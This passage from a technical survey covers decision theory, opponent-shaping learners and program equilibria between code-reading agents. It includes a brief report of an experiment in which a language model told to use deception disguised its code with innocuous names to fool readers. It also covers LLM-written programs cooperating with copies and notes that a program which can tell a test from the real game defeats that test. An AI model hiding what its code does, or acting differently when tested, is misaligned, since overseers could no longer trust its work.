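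Joyce's proposal, that an agent should deliberate until its beliefs settle, doesn't by itself stop the buyer from losing money on average. Suppose the seller errs only by predicting that the agent will buy the other box. An agent that leans towards box 1 infers that the money is probably in box 2, so it leans towards box 2, and its beliefs settle only when it considers both purchases equally likely. It then expects to gain 50 cents from buying either box, so it still buys one. Its beliefs can't settle on declining, because if it were sure to decline, it would think both boxes were full with a probability of at least 75% and would expect to gain at least $1.25 from buying either one. Philosophers call an option ratifiable if it still looks best to an agent that knows it will choose that option, and none of the three options is ratifiable. Deliberation thus leads to a tie between the boxes,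 and the agent avoids an expected loss only if it breaks the tie in a way that the seller can't foresee.

In *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, Solomon appeals to caution in the Frustrater, a closely related problem devised by Jack Spencer and Ian Wells that also has a safe third option. A cautious buyer might refuse an even chance of gaining $2 or losing $1. But a seller who is right 95% of the time can put $19 in the boxes and still earn 5 cents per sale. The buyer would then need an extreme aversion to risk to refuse what looks like at least an even chance of gaining $18 or losing $1.

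A CDT agent could instead evaluate whole plans on Monday and stick to the best one. It would then refuse to pay the 20 cents, because declining everything is certainly better, but it would still lose money if the seller just offered the boxes. Such an agent also has to decide when a plan begins. If it made a trivial decision, such as whether to eat a peppermint, the day before Newcomb's predictor scanned it, it would take one box, but without that earlier decision it might take both.

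The most successful repair that Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss gives the agent several probability distributions instead of one. Under one distribution, box 1 is probably empty, and under another, box 2 is. The agent judges each option by the distribution that makes it look worst, so it buys neither box and loses nothing to the seller. It still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and defects against a copy of itself, because defecting has the higher payoff under every distribution.

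### When the environment responds to the policy

Many agents learn by trial and error which actions bring rewards, called reinforcement learning, rather than applying a built-in decision theory. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied what happens to such agents when rewards depend on both their actions and their policy, which is the probability of each action in each situation.

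One example is a self-driving car that alternates at random between careful and aggressive days. Other drivers don't know which kind of day it is, so they treat the car the same on both, and careful driving gets better results. If a company then deploys thousands of cars that always drive carefully, other drivers learn this and start cutting them off. The experiment missed this response because it measured the effect of careful actions rather than of a careful policy.

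A value-based learner estimates the future reward of each action and increasingly picks the action with the highest estimate. In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills box B with the same probability p with which the agent takes one box. A full box B is worth 10 and box A is worth 5:

| | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Taking one box | 10p |
| Taking both boxes | 10p + 5 |
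| Following the policy as a whole | 5 + 5p |

The best policy is to always take one box, which yields 10. But whatever its current policy, the learner finds that taking both boxes yields 5 more, so it shifts towards that action and ends up with 5. The same problem arises when it learns against a copy that always follows its current policy but makes its own random draws. The learner finds that defecting yields 1 more, although it would earn the most by always cooperating.

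Bell and colleagues proved that if a value-based learner settles on a policy, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that it uses only actions that are best given that policy. The theorem assumes that the learner's estimates become accurate and that it eventually almost always picks the action with the highest estimate. Against an opponent that shares the learner's policy, the ratifiable policies are exactly those that form a Nash equilibrium when both players use them. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the only such policy is to defect.

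A learner that stops exploring early can escape this result. It may settle on any single action, including cooperation, because it never collects enough evidence that the alternative gives a higher reward. If it settles on cooperation for this reason, more experience would lead it to stop cooperating.

### Learners that never settle

A ratifiable policy always exists if rewards change smoothly with the policy, but the learner may not reach it. In Bell and colleagues' version of Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy chooses each city with equal probability. One common kind of learner takes the action with the highest estimated reward, except for occasional random experiments. It can't settle on even odds because it nearly always prefers one city. Death goes to whichever city the learner prefers, so the estimate for that city falls and the learner switches.

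A softmax learner chooses each action with a probability that rises smoothly with the action's estimated value, and it favors the highest-valued actions more strongly as a setting called the temperature falls. Bell and colleagues simulated this learner on a variant in which the best policy, which is also the ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time. The learner reliably reached this policy when the temperature fell slowly enough. They also constructed a problem with three actions in which softmax learners almost surely never settle. The only ratifiable policy in that problem is an even mixture of the three actions, and a learner that comes near it moves away again.

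In a more natural example, Bell and colleagues let a learner play rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with the same policy, scoring a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −10. If both always play rock, every round is a draw and the learner gets 0, the best possible average. But then paper looks better because it beats rock, so the learner moves to paper, then to scissors and back to rock. The only ratifiable policy is to play each move a third of the time, which earns (1 + 0 − 10)/3 = −3 on average, the worst of any policy in this game. In the simulations, learners kept cycling, and in one set of runs each cycle took longer than the last. Bell and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that these learners never converge.

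Learners that assign values to whole policies can avoid these problems, because they compare what happens under each policy. Conitzer and Oesterheld mention several learning methods that lead to EDT-like behaviour for this or similar reasons, but consider it an open question whether any would cooperate with near-copies in complex environments. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes a working agent for small Newcomb-like problems that plans for the worst case, meaning the lowest expected reward across a set of possible distributions. This approach resembles the repair that protected the buyer of boxes, but the agent also allows for rewards that depend on its policy.

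### Learning with the other's learning in view

The other party is usually also a learner that changes its policy as it plays. A naive learner treats the other party's policy as fixed, works out which small change to its own policy would raise its payoff fastest, and makes that change. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two naive learners usually end up defecting.

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a learner, LOLA, that anticipates the other's next change:

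```
Naive learner:  changes θ₁ to raise  V₁(θ₁, θ₂)
LOLA:           changes θ₁ to raise  V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)
                where  Δθ₂ = η · ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)
```

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the numbers that determine the two policies, and V₁ and V₂ are the players' expected payoffs. The gradient ∇₂V₂ is the change in θ₂ that raises the second player's payoff fastest, and η is the step size. Because this change depends on θ₁, the first player can influence what the second learns. If the first player rewards cooperation and punishes defection, the second will next move towards cooperation, which benefits the first. Researchers call this opponent shaping.

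Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a game where each player receives −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 0 and the cooperator −3. Each policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible result of the previous round. The table shows average payoffs per round.

| First learner | Second learner | First's payoff | Second's payoff |
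|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA | Naive | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA | LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |

LOLA earns more than a naive learner when the two play each other, but the naive learner still does better than it would against another naive learner. In a separate set of 50 runs, pairs of LOLA learners played tit-for-tat 81.0% of the time, compared with 20.8% for naive pairs. The learners in these tests knew each other's exact policies. In a game where two players collect coloured coins, LOLA learners picked up their own colour about 80% of the time when they knew each other's parameters, and about 60% when they had to infer the parameters from behaviour.

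### A false model of the other learner

LOLA's formula assumes that the other player is a naive learner. When two LOLA learners meet, both are wrong, because each is also trying to shape the other's learning and neither has a hypothesis that allows for this. Second-order LOLA assumes that the other player is an ordinary LOLA learner, so it is still wrong about a copy of itself. In Foerster and colleagues' test, second-order LOLA scored −1.17 against ordinary LOLA, which scored −1.14. Both did worse than two ordinary LOLA learners playing each other.

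Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, asked what happens if the orders continue without end. They proved that if the predicted steps settle down to a limit, under mild conditions, two learners that use this limit have correct models of each other. But the steps may not settle. In a simple game, player 1 chooses a number x and player 2 a number y, and they try to keep these losses low:

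```
L₁ = (x + y)² − 2x          L₂ = (x + y)² − 2y
```

Suppose both learners start at 0 and the step size is 1. A naive learner raises its number by 2. A LOLA learner, expecting the other to do that, raises its own by 6. Learners of the next two orders raise theirs by 14 and 30, and the steps keep growing with each order.

COLA avoids the endless series by looking directly for a consistent pair of update rules, f₁ and f₂:

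```
f₁ = −α · ∇₁ L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂)
f₂ = −α · ∇₂ L₂(θ₁ + f₁, θ₂)
```

Each rule is the best small step given the step that the other rule takes, with α as the step size. Two neural networks represent the rules, and training reduces the difference between the two sides of the equations. In the game above, with a step size of 1, the squared error was 128 for LOLA, 131,072 for sixth-order LOLA, and almost zero for COLA. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, COLA reached nearly the best total payoff when it assumed large steps, using a noisy policy similar to tit-for-tat. When it assumed small steps, it defected like the other methods.

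LOLA learners sometimes leave a good stable outcome because each tries to shape the other without adapting in turn, which researchers call arrogance. Willi and colleagues proved that consistent rules, in which each learner models the other correctly as in COLA, can have the same fault, even though many had blamed it on LOLA's false model. They also proved that more than one consistent pair of rules can exist, so two learners might not choose the same pair. COLA needs full access to the other player's payoffs and parameters.

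### Cooperation through mutual extortion

Later methods drop many of LOLA's requirements. Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, note that LOLA has to know the other player's learning rule, relies on noisy estimates and accounts only for the immediate effect on that player's learning. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, instead trained agents that remember many successive games. Such an agent can observe how the other player changes and learn to influence it without seeing its parameters or knowing its learning rule.

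Their explanation of why this leads to cooperation starts with extortion, the best strategy against a naive learner. An extortionist teaches the learner to cooperate while giving it less in return. When two extortionists meet, each pushes the other towards cooperating, and both learn to cooperate more.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, obtained this effect with ordinary reinforcement learning. Their agents played 100-round games, half against another learning agent and half against simple opponents with random fixed strategies. The agents were not told which kind of opponent they faced. They learned to work out the opponent's strategy during a game and adapt to it, and they came to cooperate with each other.

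To test the explanation, Weis and colleagues froze an agent that had learned to adapt and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, scoring about 0.9 per round with one training method and 1.25 with another; mutual cooperation scores 1. When two extortionists trained together, they moved towards cooperation, although with the second method some pairs later collapsed into defection.

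In another test, the agents received a description of each fixed opponent and a signal that identified other learning agents. They ended up defecting against each other, as did agents that had trained only with another learner. An agent without the signal has to adapt during the game, so the other agent can influence it. The signal lets an agent learn a separate response to other learners, and it learns to defect. Recognising a similar agent made cooperation less likely because these learners had no way to use the similarity.

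Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, used a neural network to discover the learning rule itself. The resulting learner, DUOS, receives only its own payoffs and the moves played. In their version of the game, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Each pair played 50 matches of 20 rounds. The table compares DUOS with three earlier methods. M-FOS and SHAPER learn to shape opponents over many matches, and LOLA-OM is LOLA with an estimate of the opponent's policy. The last column rescales the scores so that the lowest in the tournament is 0 and the highest is 1.

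| Method | Payoff against a naive learner | Naive learner's payoff | Score against its own copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 3.96 | 0.90 | 1.000 |
| M-FOS | 3.88 | 1.08 | 0.005 |
| SHAPER | 3.53 | 1.57 | 0.327 |
| LOLA-OM | 2.90 | 2.60 | 0.428 |

By the end, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in only 16.4%. When Lee and colleagues replayed the games with DUOS's final policy fixed from the first match, the naive learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, so its cooperation depended on how DUOS's policy changed over time and not on the final policy alone. M-FOS exploited the naive learner almost as well but did very badly against its own copy. It had trained only against naive learners, and a version that also trained against other M-FOS learners came close to full cooperation.

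Two DUOS learners cooperated in 93.4% of rounds and in 99.8% towards the end, even when their rules came from separate training runs. But 40% of the initial training consisted of games between copies, with each copy rewarded by the average of both payoffs. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 2.5 instead of 5, while mutual cooperation still earns 3. This is close to Schwarz's proposal to change the copies' goals, so the result doesn't show that purely selfish training would have taught DUOS to cooperate with itself.

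## Cooperation between programs that can read each other's code

LOLA and its successors influence another learner over many rounds, so they don't work when there is only one round. Programs can influence each other more directly, because one can take another's source code as input. In a program game, each player submits a program instead of a move. Each program receives the other's source code and outputs "cooperate" or "defect", and the players collect the usual payoffs. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this larger game, meaning neither player gains by submitting a different program.

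### Cooperating only with an exact copy

Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium in 2004 with the rule mentioned earlier, which cooperates only with a program whose text is identical.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses the name CliqueBot for a program that cooperates only within a clique of identical programs. The paper credits the idea to earlier papers by R. Preston McAfee (1984) and J. V. Howard (1988).

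CliqueBot needs its own text for the comparison. It can't contain a full quotation of itself, because that quotation would have to contain another, and so on forever. Programmers solve this problem with quining. The program stores a template once and uses it twice, first as instructions for assembling the text and then as the quoted part.

Two CliqueBots cooperate and get 3 each. If one player submits any other program, the texts no longer match and the other player's CliqueBot defects, so the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so mutual cooperation is a program equilibrium.

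A follower of causal decision theory has no objection to this kind of cooperation. The argument for defecting assumes that a player's choice can't affect the other player's move. In a program game, the other program reads the player's code, so submitting different code changes its move. The programs don't weigh any options, since the people who submit them have already done so. Program games work around the agent's assumption that the two players' choices are independent but don't correct it, so they don't help twins who can't see each other's code.

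Tennenholtz also proved a "folk theorem", a result that describes every payoff an equilibrium can produce. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) states that a program equilibrium can produce a set of average payoffs if and only if the players could reach those payoffs by choosing their moves independently, perhaps at random, and each player gets at least its minimax payoff. A player's minimax payoff is the most it can get when the others try to minimize its payoff, which is 1 in the prisoner's dilemma. To produce these payoffs, each program checks whether the other is the agreed one, plays its agreed part if so, and otherwise punishes the other player.

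The theorem also allows unequal agreements. If one program always cooperates and the other cooperates two thirds of the time, the first player gets 2 on average and the second gets 3⅓. Both get more than 1, so the threat of punishment can sustain this agreement too. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, and the theorem gives no reason to expect one of these outcomes over another.

CliqueBot's weakness is that it checks only the other program's text. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of adding a comment, a note in the code that the computer ignores, to one of two CliqueBots. Both then defect, as they would if a variable were renamed. Barasz and colleagues expect a world of CliqueBots to resemble a war between incompatible cliques. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable texts, but would have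 to work out in advance which programs belong on it.

### FairBot

A better program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how that program is written. The obvious method is to run the other program and copy its move. This works against a program that always cooperates or always defects, but it never finishes against a copy of itself, because each run starts another run.

Barasz and colleagues studied a program called FairBot, which instead looks for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Numbers can encode programs and proofs, so PA can express statements about what a program does and about what PA can prove. A proof about a program can be much shorter than the program's run. This lets FairBot reason about a program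 as slow as itself, whereas AIXItl had to fit every hypothesis into its time limit.

No program can exploit FairBot as long as PA proves only true statements, because FairBot cooperates only when PA proves that the other program will cooperate. The outcome is harder to see when two FairBots meet. Each one's choice depends on what it can prove about the other's, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent.

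Vladimir Slepnev first showed that they cooperate. The argument uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If □X stands for "PA contains a proof of X", Löb's theorem is:

```
If PA proves  □X → X,  then PA proves X.
```

The condition means that PA can prove "if X has a proof, then X is true". By Löb's theorem, PA can prove this only for statements X that it also proves outright. If PA could prove it for every X, PA would prove every statement, including false ones.

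The derivation for two FairBots takes five lines, all of which PA can prove:

```
A:  the first FairBot cooperates with the second
B:  the second FairBot cooperates with the first

1.   □A → B   and   □B → A
2.   (□A and □B)  →  (A and B)
3.   □(A and B)   →  (□A and □B)
4.   □(A and B)   →  (A and B)
5.   A and B
```

Line 1 describes the programs. If there is a proof that the first FairBot cooperates, the second finds it and cooperates, and vice versa. Line 2 combines the two halves. Line 3 holds because a proof of "A and B" also proves each part. Line 4 follows from lines 2 and 3 and is the condition of Löb's theorem with "A and B" as X. The theorem then gives line 5. So there is a proof that both cooperate, both FairBots find it, and each player gets 3.

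The proof of Löb's theorem shows how this escapes the endless regress. Applied to FairBots, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Logicians can construct a sentence S that is equivalent to "if S has a proof, both FairBots cooperate".
2. Suppose S has a proof. Then PA can also prove that S has a proof, and the two together give a proof that both FairBots cooperate.
3. The FairBots find that proof and cooperate. So if S has a proof, both cooperate.
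4. Step 3 is the content of S, so the argument so far is itself a proof of S. By step 3, both cooperate.

No similar argument leads to mutual defection, because FairBot searches only for a proof of cooperation and defects only if that search fails.

Two FairBots cooperate without having to recognise each other as copies. They do so even if they are written in different programming languages, and in many cases even if they search for proofs from different axioms.

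### PrudentBot and the unconditional cooperator

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which earns it 3 when it could have had 4. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to collect the extra point. PrudentBot cooperates only if the other program passes two tests:

1. PA proves that the other program cooperates with PrudentBot.
2. PA+1 proves that the other program defects against a program that always defects.

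An unconditional cooperator fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot passes both, as does another PrudentBot.

PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent. To show that FairBot defects against an unconditional defector, one has to show that FairBot finds no proof that the defector cooperates. An inconsistent system proves everything, and PA can't prove its own consistency, so PA can't rule out such a proof, but PA+1 can. If PrudentBot used plain PA for both tests, it would no longer cooperate with itself.

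Barasz and colleagues proved that something like the second test is necessary. If a program of this type cooperates with FairBot and considers only how the other program treats it, it must also cooperate with unconditional cooperators.

Barasz and colleagues use the example of a cold virus to argue against seeing FairBot's generosity to unconditional cooperators as a virtue. Someone with a cold is deciding whether to go out. The virus could have mutated and put this person in hospital but didn't, so one could describe it as a player that always cooperates, yet nobody would feel obliged to return the favour by infecting their friends. The example works because nobody cares about the virus, and it is less persuasive when the unconditional cooperator is a badly written program acting for a person. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) gives another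 reason to prefer PrudentBot, which is that it could drive unconditional cooperators out of a population and so make it harder for unconditional defectors to survive.

No program, including PrudentBot, can be the best against every opponent, because someone can always write an opponent that defects against that program alone and cooperates with all others. Barasz and colleagues also describe an opponent that cooperates only with programs it can prove would cooperate with an unconditional defector. PrudentBot would defect against an unconditional defector, so this opponent defects against PrudentBot. They doubt that anyone would meet such an opponent in practice.

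### Proofs of limited length

FairBot as described may search forever, so Critch studied a version that checks only proofs of up to k characters and defects if it finds none. He proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which implies that two copies of this program cooperate if k is large enough. Critch and colleagues asked roughly 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the two copies would do. After five minutes of discussion, about 95% guessed that the search would end without a proof and the program would defect.

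A reversed version of this program cooperates unless it finds a proof, within the limit k, that the other program defects. It never defects against a program that cooperates. But when k is large, two copies of it defect against each other, by the same argument with the two moves swapped. If k is only 10, no useful proof fits within the limit, and the copies cooperate because neither can prove what the other will do.

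A third program defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program defects". Critch and colleagues set its game against an unconditional cooperator as an easy exercise and gave mutual cooperation as the answer. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) used Löb's theorem to refute this in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. If the program doesn't cooperate, any statement of the form "if I cooperate, then …" is true in logic. A proof that the program defects would therefore also prove the statement above, and finding that proof would make the program defect. By Löb's theorem such a proof exists, so the program defects even though its opponent always cooperates. FDT has a similar problem when it supposes that an algorithm does something it doesn't do.

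Critch and colleagues could only conjecture what happens when limited FairBot plays its mirror image, the program made by swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in FairBot's code. Duclaux and colleagues settled the question for a proof system that treats the two moves alike, so that making the same swap throughout a proof produces another valid proof of the same length. In that system, the two programs must make opposite moves. Since FairBot never cooperates with a defector, it defects and gets 4, while its mirror image cooperates and gets 0.

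Other games remain undecided because a program may have to prove that another program's search fails. Showing that no proof of up to k characters exists can take more than k characters. Duclaux and colleagues traced these cases to an open question in logic: how long must a proof be to show that a system has no short contradiction? PrudentBot's second test relies on such failed searches. Barasz and colleagues were confident that all their programs have limited versions, but Critch and colleagues list a limited PrudentBot as an open problem.

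Nobody has worked out how large k must be for two FairBots to cooperate, and *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) poses this as an open problem for mathematicians. The time needed to check every possible text of up to k characters also grows exponentially with k. Critch and colleagues reply that the programs can check the texts in any order, so if the proof that two FairBots cooperate comes first, both finish in a fraction of a second. This helps with opponents for which somebody has already written the proof, but Cooper and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about what a large neural network will do.

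### Simulation that stops at random

Simulation works on programs that nobody understands, provided that it stops. Oesterheld (2019), in *Robust program equilibrium*, makes it stop with a small change:

```
with probability ε:   cooperate
otherwise:            run the other program on this program's text,
                      and make the same move
```

When two copies play each other, the first either cooperates at once or runs the second, which either cooperates at once or runs the first, and so on. Each run ends the chain with probability ε, so the chain has 1/ε runs on average. If ε is 0.1, the average is ten runs, and about one chain in 200 has more than 50. The last run cooperates and every earlier run copies it, so both players always get 3.

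Each run needs fresh randomness. If every run started the same pseudorandom generator from the same seed, they would all draw the same result, and the simulation would either stop immediately or never stop.

To see whether another program could do better against this one, suppose it cooperates with probability q. A simulated program receives the same input as the real one, so it can't cooperate only when someone is simulating it. With the usual payoffs:

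```
Chance that Oesterheld's program cooperates:   ε + (1 − ε)q
Average payoff of the other program:           1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)q
```

Always defecting (q = 0) earns 1 + 3ε, which is 1.3 at ε = 0.1, and always cooperating (q = 1) earns 3. If ε is below 2/3, the payoff rises with q, so no program can earn more than 3 and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

Oesterheld compares this program to tit-for-tat, with the chain of simulations in place of earlier rounds. Other strategies for repeated games can become programs for a single round in the same way. Oesterheld later showed in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) that this program and the proof-based FairBot also cooperate with each other.

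The table shows what each program earns on average, with ε set to 0.1.

| | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against an unconditional defector | Against its exact copy | Against a copy with an added comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Oesterheld's program | 3 | 0.9 | 3 | 3 |

Oesterheld's program is the only one of the four that a defector can exploit, because it sometimes cooperates without simulating the other program. A smaller ε reduces the loss but makes the simulation longer. At ε = 0.01, the program loses 0.01 points to a defector, but against its copy it needs 100 runs on average. If a single run already takes a lot of compute, as it does for a large model, the compute for those runs could outweigh the benefit of cooperating.

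### Three or more players

With three players, each program has two others to simulate. If ε is 0.1, each run starts 1.8 new runs on average, so the number of runs can grow forever. A program could simulate just one of the others, chosen at random, but Cooper and colleagues give an example where this fails.

In one three-player game, each player gets 6 if all cooperate. Player 2 or player 3 can raise its own payoff to 11 by defecting. Player 1 can't gain by defecting, but it can take 3 points from either of the other two players and give them to the other. If player 2 defects and only player 1 punishes it, player 2 still gets 8. If player 3 also defects in response, player 2 gets 5, less than it would get if all cooperated. Deterring player 2 therefore requires both other players to punish it. But if player 1 simulates only player 3 and sees it defect, player 1 can't tell whether player 3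 is cheating or punishing player 2.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. Each program uses the list to determine which round of an imaginary repeated game it is in. In the first round, it moves without simulating anyone. In any later round, it simulates every player in all the earlier rounds and responds to that history. The simulated programs receive the list with its first entries removed, which puts them in earlier rounds, so the process has to end.

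With a shared list, these programs can produce any achievable payoffs that give every player more than its minimax payoff, which are nearly all the payoffs covered by Tennenholtz's theorem. Cooper and colleagues proved that no simulation-based programs can match the theorem in every game without a shared list. They can match it when each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions, one from each player's move. This is true of the three-player game and of the prisoner's dilemma used here, where a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other 3. It is still unknown which equilibria are possible in other games.

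### When the other player sees only part of the program

All these results assume that the text a program reads is the text the other player really runs. Duclaux and colleagues studied what happens when a program gets only probabilities for which program it is facing. They proved that if both players can always swap in a program that looks the same to the other but makes a different move, equilibria without randomising can produce only the outcomes that such equilibria produce in the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. Testing a program on sample inputs has the same weakness if the program can distinguish a test from the real game.

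They also calculated the outcome of every game between eight programs, including limited FairBot, its mirror image and the two unconditional programs. With full information, mutual defection was still an equilibrium, but there were also cooperative equilibria, and limited FairBot had a probability of at least 1/9 in every fully cooperative one. They then simulated populations in which the more successful programs spread, and every population ended in full cooperation. Some of the games depend on the open question about failed searches, and under the opposite assumption about them, 95.9% of populations ended in full cooperation.

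Cooperation disappeared abruptly as programs had less information about their opponents. In one series, each program cooperated only if it assigned a probability of at least 80% to its opponent being one it would want to cooperate with. Every population reached full cooperation when the information removed 48% of the uncertainty about the opponent, but every population defected at 47%. The exact threshold depends on the eight programs, which the researchers chose by hand.

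### Programs written by language models

For a long time, people wrote all the programs in this field. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write them instead. They first tested whether models can predict a program's behavior from its code. Given 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the models had to say whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an unconditional cooperator. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time, and still right 84.2% of the time when the comments were removed and every name in the code was replaced with a random string. The same changes to a copy of CliqueBot would stop CliqueBot from recognizing it.

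In the main experiment, two instances of Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. One game was the prisoner's dilemma over ten rounds, with the usual payoffs except that a lone defector got 5 points. The other was a coin-collecting game like the one used to test LOLA, in which taking a coin of the other player's colour earns a point but reduces the other player's score by two. Each program could read the other's code while playing. After each match, the models saw each other's programs and wrote new ones, ten times in all.

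The researchers gave each instance one of three goals: to maximise its score, to do so as cooperatively as possible, or to do so using deception where useful. All three types tended to score highest against the cooperative type, though the other two exploited it only moderately. When the researchers used the scores to simulate evolution, the plain score maximisers took over in the coin game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive type.

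The programs analysed each other's code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models soon settled on simple variants of tit-for-tat that respond to the other program's moves. The experiment therefore offers little evidence that reading code led to cooperation, since tit-for-tat can sustain cooperation over ten rounds between programs that can't read each other's code.

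One deceptive instance also planned to mislead readers of its code. In the coin game, it would predict the opponent's next step with a simulation, but use harmless names to make the program look like a simple rule for chasing coins. Such names don't fool proof-based or simulation-based opponents, because a proof or a simulation depends only on what the code does, but they could fool a language model that skims the text.

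A separate test came closer to CliqueBot. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told two instances of DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar programs, without letting the instances coordinate. In ten games of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After a round in which both cooperated, both cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. Programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves would have defected throughout unless both instances had written the same text. But the researchers also suggested cooperating at first and falling back on a strategy such as tit-for-tat, so it is unclear how much comparing code contributed. A single-round game would show this, because tit-for-tat would have no earlier move to copy.

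Language models may also make the proof-based approach more practical. Duclaux and colleagues chose their programs by hand, but agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of computer-checked proofs about those programs in about two months. The programs' own brute-force searches for proofs are still far too slow to run, but if a model can write the proof beforehand, a FairBot only needs to check it.

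## What counts as the same algorithm

Two FairBots can cooperate without recognising each other as copies. But an agent that follows functional decision theory (FDT) has to know where its algorithm runs, because it chooses the algorithm's output in all of those places. Levinstein and Soares note in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020) that a full specification of FDT will require a theory of "algorithmic similarity".

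### Four definitions and four cases

Two programs might count as the same algorithm if they have identical code, give the same output on every input, give the same output on the input at hand, or carry out the same computation in different forms. The table applies each definition to four cases.

| | Identical code | Same output on every input | Same output on this input | Same computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
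| A program and a version with an extra line that never runs | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A cooperating program and a twin that defects when more than $1,000 is at stake | No | No | Yes, up to $1,000 | Debatable |
| One language model with two prompts | Yes, if the prompt is an input; no, if it is part of the program | As for code | Depends on the prompts | As for code |
| Two calculators with different notation | No | Depends on how one reads the displays | Depends on how one reads the displays | Depends on how one reads the displays |

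Requiring identical code is too strict, since an unused line doesn't change what a program does. Requiring only identical output on every input is too loose for computer scientists. *Theoretical Computer Science for the Working Category Theorist* (2017) points out that mergesort and quicksort both sort lists but are different algorithms. The looser test is good enough for a single game, where the programs' moves matter but how they choose them doesn't.

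*Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* notes that no general procedure can determine whether two programs compute the same function. Computing the same function is also a stricter standard than a player needs. The twin in the second row isn't equivalent to the original, but the two still make the same move in a game for $10.

Two programs can give the same output on the current input without being the same algorithm. A program that always defects gives the same output as an agent that deliberates and then defects, but it would have defected whatever the agent had decided. The argument for cooperating with a copy requires that the copy would have chosen differently if the agent had.

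The fourth definition is closest to what people mean by "the same algorithm", and it is the hardest to make precise. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2008) argues that no suitable equivalence relation exists. Under an equivalence relation, if A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C. But a long series of edits, each too small to matter, may end in a program that few people would call the same as the original.

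*When are two algorithms the same? Towards addressing Hilbert's 24th problem* (2025) replaces the yes-or-no question with a distance between programs, based on the chains of transformations that turn one into the other without changing what it computes. The distance is defined only for programs that compute the same function, so it doesn't apply to the high-stakes twin and its original.

Whether two instances of a language model count as the same algorithm depends on where the program ends and its input begins. Two instances whose prompts differ only in the client's name will probably make the same choice. If one prompt adds "always defect", their shared weights give little reason to expect the same choice.

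### The foreign calculator

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) argues that there may be no fact about whether two physical machines run the same algorithm. Suppose a foreign calculator is just like an ordinary one, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. If the sign has its usual meaning, the foreign calculator works out a sum and gives the negative of the answer, which is a different algorithm. If a minus sign marks positive numbers in that country, the two calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation.

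MacAskill holds that there is no deeper fact beyond how people interpret the displays. In that case, whether a predictor's simulation runs the player's algorithm is also a matter of interpretation, and FDT recommends one-boxing under one interpretation and two-boxing under another. On most accounts of physical computation, a single process can also run many algorithms at once. If some process in the US economy happened to have the same structure as an FDT agent's algorithm, the agent would have to imagine the economy changing with its choice.

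MacAskill adds that FDT needs a sharp boundary between simple physical causes and predictors, where none seems to exist. In a series of Newcomb problems, whatever determines whether box B is full could change in tiny steps from a simple physical cause into a predictor. At some point, a trivial change would switch FDT's advice from taking both boxes to taking one.

Schwarz also asks how much of its algorithm an agent should imagine changing. When the agent supposes that its algorithm gives a different output in one problem, can it hold the outputs in other problems fixed? If it can't, FDT may recommend an act in one problem because a different act has advantages in another.

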